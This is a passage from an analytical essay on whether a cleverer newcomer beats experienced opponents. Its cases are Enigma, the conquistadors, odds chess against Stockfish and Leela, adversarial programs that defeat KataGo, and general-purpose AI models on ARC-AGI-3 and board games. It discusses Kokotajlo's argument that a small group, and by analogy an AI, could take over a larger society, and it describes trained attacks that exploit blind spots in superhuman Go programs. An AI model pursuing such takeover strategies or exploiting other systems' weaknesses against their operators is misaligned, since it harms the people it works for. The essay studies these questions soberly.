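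Enigma's users could also change it, unlike the long-dead people who wrote the old ciphers that AI models have recently solved. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth rotor, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, among the best reasoners in Britain, could not read their messages for ten months. They needed the help of books that British sailors took from a sinking U-boat to regain access. Meanwhile, as Lloyd notes, German codebreakers were reading Allied convoy signals.

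### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, used older cases to argue in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) that a small group can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean in less than a decade.

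Kokotajlo was arguing against the simple view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquerors had better weapons than their opponents, but he thinks this advantage was modest. They won with a tiny share of the world's resources by exploiting divisions among their opponents and gaining strength from each victory. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He later said in a talk that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

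Many historians would dispute the word "small". Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the story of a handful of Spaniards defeating an empire leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. By the final siege of the Aztec capital, about 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, because recruiting an enemy's enemies is the kind of thing a clever newcomer might do. But the allies had their own aims, and may have thought they were using Cortés.

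Disease also helped the Spanish. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. A few months later smallpox swept through the city and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler and his heir, which set off a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. The Spanish did not plan any of this. Albuquerque succeeded without such help, which suggests that disease does not explain everything. However, he took ports he could reach with ships carrying cannon, and never tried to rule an inland empire.

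Restall's most relevant point here is that the Spaniards were following a routine. They had been conquering Caribbean islands since the 1490s, and had learned to find interpreters, recruit allies and seize the local ruler. Cortés had spent 15 years in the Caribbean and joined the conquest of Cuba. Pizarro had been in the Americas for over 20 years and knew what Cortés had done. The Aztecs and Incas knew the land better, but they had never fought Europeans, while the Spaniards had long experience of this kind of war. Pizarro was therefore better able than Atahualpa to predict what his opponent would do.

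The conquerors' cleverness is also hard to judge because they wrote much of the record. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish authors recast a war of exploitation as a just one. They had similar reasons to present luck or their allies' decisions as their own cunning.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Time to first success | Experience the newcomers could use | How the opponents adapted |
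|---|---|---|---|
| Depth charges | About six months | Two years of attack reports | U-boats could dive sooner, but those caught on the surface stayed vulnerable |
| Convoy size | About a year | Records of earlier convoys | More U-boats per convoy |
| Enigma, Poland | A few months | Lists of settings bought from a German official | More rotors in 1938 |
| Enigma, Britain | About six months after the Polish briefing | Polish methods, then captured books | A fourth rotor in 1942 |
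| Mexico | Two years | Nearly 30 years of Caribbean conquests | Drove the Spaniards out once, before smallpox struck |
| Peru | Under a year after the final landing | The same, and Cortés's example | Learned to fight cavalry, but only after losing their capital |

In each case the newcomers succeeded within about two years and had access to somebody's experience, which their opponents could not block. Their opponents were also slow to see what was beating them. German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure, so the Germans changed it as a precaution rather than in response to a known break. The Incas, however, understood their problem quite soon. In 1536 they besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco and destroyed several relief columns by rolling boulders onto them in mountain passes, where horses were useless. By then the Spaniards had native allies and a steady supply of reinforcements.

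### What a fair sample would include

People remember these cases because the newcomers won. Suppose 100 clever outsiders take on experienced opponents and ten succeed. If historians write books about all ten successes but only five of the failures, a reader of those books will think that outsiders win two times in three. (The numbers are invented.)

Failures are easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru, yet he died on the Mississippi in 1542 after three years searching for another rich empire. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to use horses and pikes against the Spaniards, drove them out around 1600 and stayed independent for more than two centuries.

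British science had failures as well. Waters blames Frederick Lindemann, the physicist who advised Churchill, for making the navy count ships as convoy losses even when they were sunk after leaving their escort. This made convoys look more dangerous, and sailing alone safer, than they were. Waters loathed Lindemann, so his estimate of the harm may be too high, but the statistical mistake is clear. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who analysed losses at Bomber Command, recalled in a Web of Stories interview that it kept out independent people like Blackett. Dyson also found that by 1944 experienced bomber crews were no more likely to survive a mission than new ones, though they had been earlier in the war. He later attributed this to German fighters with upward-firing guns, which attacked from below, where crews could not see them. So experience could lose its value for defenders too, even when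 no newcomer was cleverer.

For a fair sample, researchers would choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome. They might take every operational research section of the war, or every Spanish expedition of conquest between 1500 and 1550, and record how each one did. For the research sections, they would also record which recommendations commanders adopted and estimate what experienced staff would have done without them.

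The comparison should also count experienced people who reasoned their way to an improvement. Lloyd describes a Japanese torpedo officer named Hara who wondered in 1932 why his practice shots missed so often. He used algebra and trigonometry to calculate a better course for a destroyer firing torpedoes, and the Japanese navy changed its methods as a result. Hara needed experience as well as mathematics, because he noticed the problem only after years of watching torpedoes miss.

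## Matches between people and game-playing machines

A chess program can play thousands of games under the same conditions, so researchers can change how long it practises, how far it looks ahead or how it models its opponent, and measure the effect on the score. They can't do the same with history, for example by rerunning the Battle of the Atlantic without Blackett's scientists.

In such programs, training takes the place of experience. Search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies during the game, is their closest equivalent to reasoning. The comparison is loose, because most of these programs can play only one game, and they rely on their training to judge the positions their search reaches.

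### More practice than a lifetime allows

Many of the strongest programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) recounts that it needed about 20 million games, or four hours, to play better than any person. It needed 44 million games, or nine hours, to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. That is about 200 times as many games as a person would play at ten a day for sixty years.

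OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the team video game Dota 2 in ten months before it beat the world champions in April 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games of the war game StarCraft II, and its agents then each played the equivalent of up to 200 years in two weeks. AlphaStar won all five games of a match against the professional Grzegorz Komincz. Komincz beat a newer version in a live game soon afterwards, partly by repeating a raid that it kept handling badly.

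Little or none of this practice was against people. The programs learned much less from each game than a human does, though their learning efficiency has since improved. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that the free Go program KataGo used games and computing power several orders of magnitude more efficiently than an earlier superhuman program. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, projects that a different kind of search could cut the training needed for chess to hundreds of thousands of games.

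### Search in place of training

Good judgement can make up for examining fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero still won because it had learned in training which moves were worth examining.

More search can also make up for less training. Andy Jones measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained many programs with different amounts of computing power and let them search for different lengths of time. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of its opponent's training would need about 225 times (15²) as much search to play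 equally well. A developer trains a program once, before the first game, and the program searches only when it has a move to choose. For a few important decisions, searching more could therefore use much less computing power than training more.

In poker the gain from search was larger. Noam Brown built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, and his *RL for LLMs* (2026) describes how the yearly contest between such programs became a race to build bigger models. In 2015 his team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown then tried having a program search during the hand. According to TwinMind's summary of one of his talks, 20 seconds of search improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. In 2017 his next program, Libratus, beat four top professionals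 over 120,000 hands. Brown's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* lists new methods of planning during play among the advances behind the win.

The 100,000-fold figure probably overstates what search can do in general. The earlier programs had answered in about a hundredth of a second, so Brown was comparing some search with almost none, and the first few seconds of search may well bring most of the benefit. Jones's and Brown's programs had also been trained. Their results show that search can replace a great deal of extra training, but not that an untrained program could reach expert play by search alone.

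### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players have long evened out mismatches by playing at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king. Odds chess measures how much material a player can give up and still win.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used handicap games against Stockfish 14 to test the claim that a much more intelligent opponent is bound to win. Titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish an estimated 3549. Without a handicap, that gap would give titotal an expected score of less than one-millionth of a point per game.

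| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | Games described | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 50 | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | about 50% |
| Queen | 30% | 10 | 90% |

With an extra queen, the amateur scored as well as a player rated about 3930 would from an equal start, so the queen was worth roughly 2,800 Elo points. The amateur avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. After both sides have lost their knights and bishops, a lead of 39 points of material to 30 becomes 27 to 18, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

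These numbers are rough, since two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. But the result for the queen is firmer, and it supports titotal's conclusion that some resource advantages are too large for skill to overcome.

Material is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who valued an extra knight at around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong player, when he played without his queen.

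The main weakness of the experiment is its choice of opponent. Stockfish looks for the best move on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly. A side without a queen loses against perfect replies, so Stockfish doesn't favor a move that would confuse an amateur over one that merely delays defeat. A strong human player giving odds would keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. Titotal partly anticipated this objection, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish by choosing traps that suit the opponent.

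### A program that expects mistakes

Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, a free program of the AlphaZero type, built what Stockfish lacked. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how, for the first year, they relied on a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. They then trained separate networks for particular odds, and these were much stronger. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the training games at knight odds were against an engine that imitated strong human players. The network could therefore learn which positions people tend to misplay.

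Leela's new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, at knight odds and with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three such matches against grandmasters. Leela scored 83% of the possible points and Komodo 33%, a difference of about 400 Elo points. This difference is only a rough measure of progress because the opponents were different and the match against Lenderman was unofficial.

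Good play in odds games can look bad by ordinary standards. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that finding the best move matters much less in these games than keeping the tension, and that Leela, already behind in material, often has to give up another pawn or two to create winning chances.

Joshi's work on search separates the value of an opponent model from general strength more cleanly than any of these matches. An ordinary search looks for good moves for both sides. The longer it runs, the better the replies it finds for the opponent, until every trap seems to fail. Joshi let the search explore the opponent's replies for a fixed number of steps and then froze how often each reply came up, including the poor ones. The program could go on improving its own moves against this imperfect opponent. He tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

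| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with an imperfect opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, looking further ahead eventually made the program play worse. At 20,000 positions, the gap between the two methods is about 450 Elo points (treating the percentages as scores) for the same amount of computation. More reasoning can be worse than less when it starts from a wrong idea of the opponent, as it similarly did for the *Spektrum* readers who solved the guessing game and lost.

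This opponent model was simply the program's own early guesses about the opponent's reply, before it had time to correct them. A newcomer could build something like it just by assuming that others look less far ahead. The volunteers' other kind of opponent model, an engine that imitates people, depends on records of human play. The new search raised the Leela bots' ratings against people online by about 150 Elo points.

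### A rook ahead in Jerusalem

Most of the bots' games against people are quick games on the website Lichess, where it is hard to know how seriously the person is playing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports a stricter test. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players played Leela for prize money at a chess club, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and ran on two of a volunteer's home computers, one of which handled up to 12 opponents at once.

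In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its score of 0.71 corresponds to a rating of 2321, about the standard of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. With so few games, luck could shift this estimate by more than 100 points in either direction. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, in which case the estimate is too low.

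The people who lost had mostly played well. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices, and some losers scored 90 to 92%. Nobody won with less than 97%. Leela kept the position chaotic and regained ground as its opponent made small errors, until one serious mistake by the opponent made the game close.

Leela also lost points because of how it models its opponent. It plays as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening went well for the human, Leela often allowed a draw by repetition. Weaker players took the draw, while stronger ones played on and risked losing. Leela's performance rating was therefore higher against the titled players, at 2417, than against the whole field.

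### Why more time helps the human

In blitz, where each player usually had three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela did far better. At rook odds, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 of its games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

Leela moves quickly in either case, so the extra minutes help only the person. Leela wins mainly through complicated tactics that master-level players can usually spot if they have enough time. With less time, they have to trust their first impression of the unfamiliar positions Leela steers them into. The 600 points therefore roughly measure how much careful thought adds to a strong player's intuition, although the grandmasters and the young players in Jerusalem were very different groups. According to Leela Chess Zero, the usual estimate for ordinary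 chess is around 500 points.

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost to Leela 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. At queen odds, he drew a match of bullet games, which are faster than blitz. Kaufman, who helps run the bots, had suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that knight odds would be about fair for Nakamura if each side had ten minutes plus five seconds a move.

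After Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that to break even with Leela in a slow game, a person needs a rating of about 2400 at rook odds and 2600, a strong grandmaster's level, at knight odds. In blitz against Leela, a person needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even at queen odds. Against Stockfish, titotal, rated 1100, won 90% of games at queen odds. The faster pace of blitz explains part of this gap of more than 1,200 points, but probably not most of it. Stockfish is no weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, so the rest must come largely from Leela being trained for odds games and accounting for its opponents' likely mistakes.

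### The challenges of March 2026

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games with a queen against a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters, grandmasters and one other player of similar strength played more than 400 games at this speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best player lost 32 to 25.

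Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day. He said the many bullet games he had played against the queen-odds bots helped him a good deal. Leela's network did not change between games, so he could learn its habits but it could not adapt to his. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, another player describes noticing that the knight-odds bot follows standard openings and beating it with a 250-year-old gambit. A first encounter therefore exaggerates the lead of a program that does not adapt.

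In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington doubted whether such contests prove anything, because people make too many blind errors in blitz. He asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that cheating is harder to detect in them and that titled players seldom play them for small prizes. Whittington's objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well people can play chess, but some real contests must be fought at blitz speed, and in those the faster thinker would keep its advantage.

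On 21 March Kaufman opened a second challenge, in which Leela started without its two knights. He expected that winning would again take one of the world's best blitz players.

### Bad players that beat superhuman Go programs

In the Leela matches, a strong program exploited human weaknesses. Weak players have also exploited KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and one captures a group of the other's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

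Their first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected version, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough for KataGo to play well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

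The adversary was a poor Go player. *Human games* records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. So a novice could beat the adversary, the adversary could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat any professional. In such cases there is no single answer to who is better, and Elo ratings cannot represent them because they require that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C.

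The adversary trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, all of it against one opponent that never changed, and it could look up how KataGo's network would evaluate any position. This kind of experience is unusual because it requires a copy of the opponent. Anyone can download KataGo, but the mathematician in the poker example could not get a copy of the professional that answered every question and never grew tired.

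People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against KataGo without computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Others later used the same method against several strong programs.

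Pelrine's version also transferred better than the adversary's. The adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had not played before. It had found the weakness through an enormous amount of practice, but Pelrine understood why the ring was vulnerable and could adjust when a program responded differently. He beat one of the two programs, Leela Zero, even when it searched 100,000 positions a move.

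KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that people first noticed programs misjudging such rings in about 2020 or 2021, and that all the programs he tested had this weakness. Apparently nobody used it to win reliably until someone trained an adversary.

Some blind spots do less harm. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes blocked chess positions in which one side has extra pieces that can never break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for the side with more pieces. Such positions are rare, and Stockfish still beats every human, since a weakness matters only if an opponent can steer the game towards it.

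### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with threatened rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved KataGo it won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this and two further defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training, in each of which it learned to beat the latest adversary before a new one learned to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

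| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks could still beat every defence, though the defences made this harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that practice on ring positions cut the success rate of a new attack on the December 2023 version to 65% when the program searched 4,096 positions and 27% when it searched 65,536. The separately trained adversary almost never beat the version that went through nine rounds once that version searched further ahead. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, since finding the attacks in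 the nine rounds took 18 times as much as learning to stop them.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People could hardly tell these variations apart and found them all easy to counter, but each one could defeat KataGo again. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

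Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the problem. A program that practises only against copies of itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so they will not exploit its mistakes. If they are right, a program can play millions of games and still have weaknesses that a few games against a different kind of player would reveal. A human novice who loses a ring of stones will probably watch for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo needed retraining and still did not learn to protect rings in general.

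### Fixed rules and free practice

Like Carlsen's rook handicap, the odds matches are weak evidence about how a clever newcomer would do, because Leela had far more knowledge of the game than its opponents and had been trained on records or imitations of how such people play.

The rules also limit how either side can use its advantage. Leela can't recruit the opponent's pieces, invent a stronger piece or delay the game until it has another queen. Titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but adds that the difference in resources could be much larger than a queen. Chess results don't reflect either effect. Chess players also take turns, so a program that decides a thousand times faster than a person still makes only one move per turn.

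In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, but a player can list every possibility, since there are only 1,326 two-card hands. A general does not have a complete list of what the enemy might be hiding, and a search cannot consider a possibility that nobody included.

Practicing these games also takes a machine little time and carries almost no risk. At an hour each, AlphaZero's 44 million games would have taken 5,000 years to play one after another. It could play them in nine hours because a computer can apply the rules of chess exactly and start again after every defeat. The Go adversary also lost almost every game at first, but those losses used up only computing time. Practice of this kind would help far less in war or diplomacy because, as Sotala noted, a program can simulate people only as well as it already understands them.

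## General-purpose AI models in games new to them

KataGo cannot play chess and Leela cannot play poker, but a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can attempt any game described to it, because it has learned from a very wide range of text and from training in step-by-step reasoning. It is therefore more like the mathematician at the poker table than a specialised program is, though it has read far more than he has.

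During training, a general-purpose AI model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. These normally stay fixed while people use the model, so during a game it can learn only from text still available to it, such as the list of earlier moves, its own reasoning and any notes it has made.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games meant to measure learning efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026 and explains its design in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. The first level of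 each game is easy and shows how the game works, while later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the model takes a moves, the model's score for that level is

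(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes ten times as many moves as a person would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

At the launch, none of the leading models did even that well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of their games to explain why. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one puzzle as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game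 in 37 moves with a false idea of what clicking did. It kept that idea in the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, little more than a player would get for the first levels alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reported that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the test preserved its reasoning from move to move. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%.

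A perfect score is well above what an ordinary newcomer achieves. The human standard for each level comes only from testers who finished it, and many did not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

It is less clear how new the games were to Astra. The foundation keeps the test games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. But it warns in its paper that developers can get around such precautions by having a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then training on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour code in its reasoning although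 the instructions had not mentioned it. Astra appeared about six months after ARC-AGI-3, which left developers time to build similar games. If Astra was trained on such games, its score partly reflects experience.

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said the key question was how robust the ability is. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. The games also have no time limit, so a model can take as long as it needs before each move.

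### Why memory mattered so much

The same model scored 62.7% or almost 100% depending on which earlier text the harness gave it. The harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves.

OpenAI had run into this problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit left room for at most about 42 pictures. In a long game, this removed the early experiments that had shown what each key did.

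OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older text instead of losing it. On the public games its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The company also had an obvious interest in a higher score. But Chollet accepted that general settings available to every customer are fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, and ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger effect:

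| Reasoning effort | Score with its own notes | Score with its reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Thinking harder about each move raised Astra's score by 24 points when it had only its notes, but made no real difference when it kept its reasoning. More reasoning was therefore a partial but poor substitute for the lost experience. Notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time, and a player whose theory turns out to be wrong may need an observation he did not record. American units in Afghanistan had a similar difficulty with the files of the units they replaced.

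Losing experience also made the test more expensive: at medium effort, it cost $48,090 with notes and $19,285 with the reasoning preserved, because a model that understands the game needs fewer moves. Even with the reasoning preserved, Astra cost about $350 for each of the 55 games.

People can also put their own experience into the harness. When researchers at Duke University supplied one designed for a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but still scored 0% on another. The foundation keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because the resulting scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

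### People and models at the same twelve games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human learners in more detail. It uses recordings of 32 adults who had each learned six of twelve simple video games in a brain scanner. The games involved tasks such as pushing obstacles, avoiding enemies and guiding other characters to safety. Players saw the objects only as coloured squares and had to discover what each one did. Eight freely downloadable models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek then played the games from written descriptions of the screen, with their past reasoning available to them.

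People solved 75% of the levels, while the language models solved between 11% and 65%. But when a model first won a level, it had usually taken about as many steps as people did. Two programs that learned each game from scratch needed orders of magnitude more steps, so the language models' general training evidently transferred to the new games. A third program, which was given a hand-written list of the kinds of rules such games might have, solved 64% of levels, almost as many as the best language model. This suggests that knowing what kinds of rules to expect helps a lot.

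The models were worse than people at using what they had found out. After their first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps for each further win, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route, including its detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. The larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it.

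The comparison of learning speed somewhat favors the models. A first win can be timed only on levels that a player eventually wins, so a weak model's figures come mostly from the easier levels. The models also received general hints about games of this kind. On the other hand, they had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, whereas people moved on after a minute regardless of how they did. These were not the strongest models of 2026, so their lower success rate is weak evidence of how a model like Astra would do.

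### Getting better with practice

Most of these games take minutes. To see whether models learn from longer experience, the research organisation Epoch AI had them play Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and builds a deck of cards. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models were unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The models received the rulebook and could keep notes between playthroughs.

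In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The models kept losing cards to "fatigue", the game's version of damage, which shortens each day's play. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, a player choosing at random lost 3.5, and the two best models lost 2.1. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck could double the achievable score and most of their playthroughs did not count towards the result. A guide containing an experienced player's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 possible objectives. Their trouble was therefore partly in applying advice, not just in working it out for themselves.

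That changed within about three months. By October, in one set-up of Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher after eight practice playthroughs than without any, and other leading models scored two or three higher. Astra scored above the median of 13 people whom Epoch AI had paid to learn the game under similar conditions.

Astra's first results were even higher. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by using one card to bypass much of the game. Earlier models had used the card without discovering this trick, though the best human player had found it. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning. In a contest, a player who discovered such a card could win with it, at least until opponents found a counter.

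An outside audit in July found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI has since observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice. General reasoning may therefore help a model new to a game decide which parts of its experience to keep, which would matter most when it has few trials.

Slay the Spire and its sequel allow a comparison between a familiar game and a newer one. The original is a single-player card game in which the player fights increasingly difficult enemies and starts again after dying. It was among the most popular independent games of the last decade, so a model could have read plenty of advice about it. The sequel came out in March 2026 and, according to *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, keeps the same core gameplay. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a researcher's page summarising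 tests on both games, reports that models could barely beat the original a few months earlier, but by October they won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

These headline figures don't separate the two games, so they can't show how much guides to the older game helped. OpenAI gives more direct evidence in a demonstration where GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in the sequel, which came out after the model's training data ended. One win can't establish a win rate, but it does show that the model wasn't relying on guides to the sequel, though much of what people have written about the original would still apply. The sequel won't be new to later models, because their training data will include writing about it.

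### One hour to write a StarCraft program

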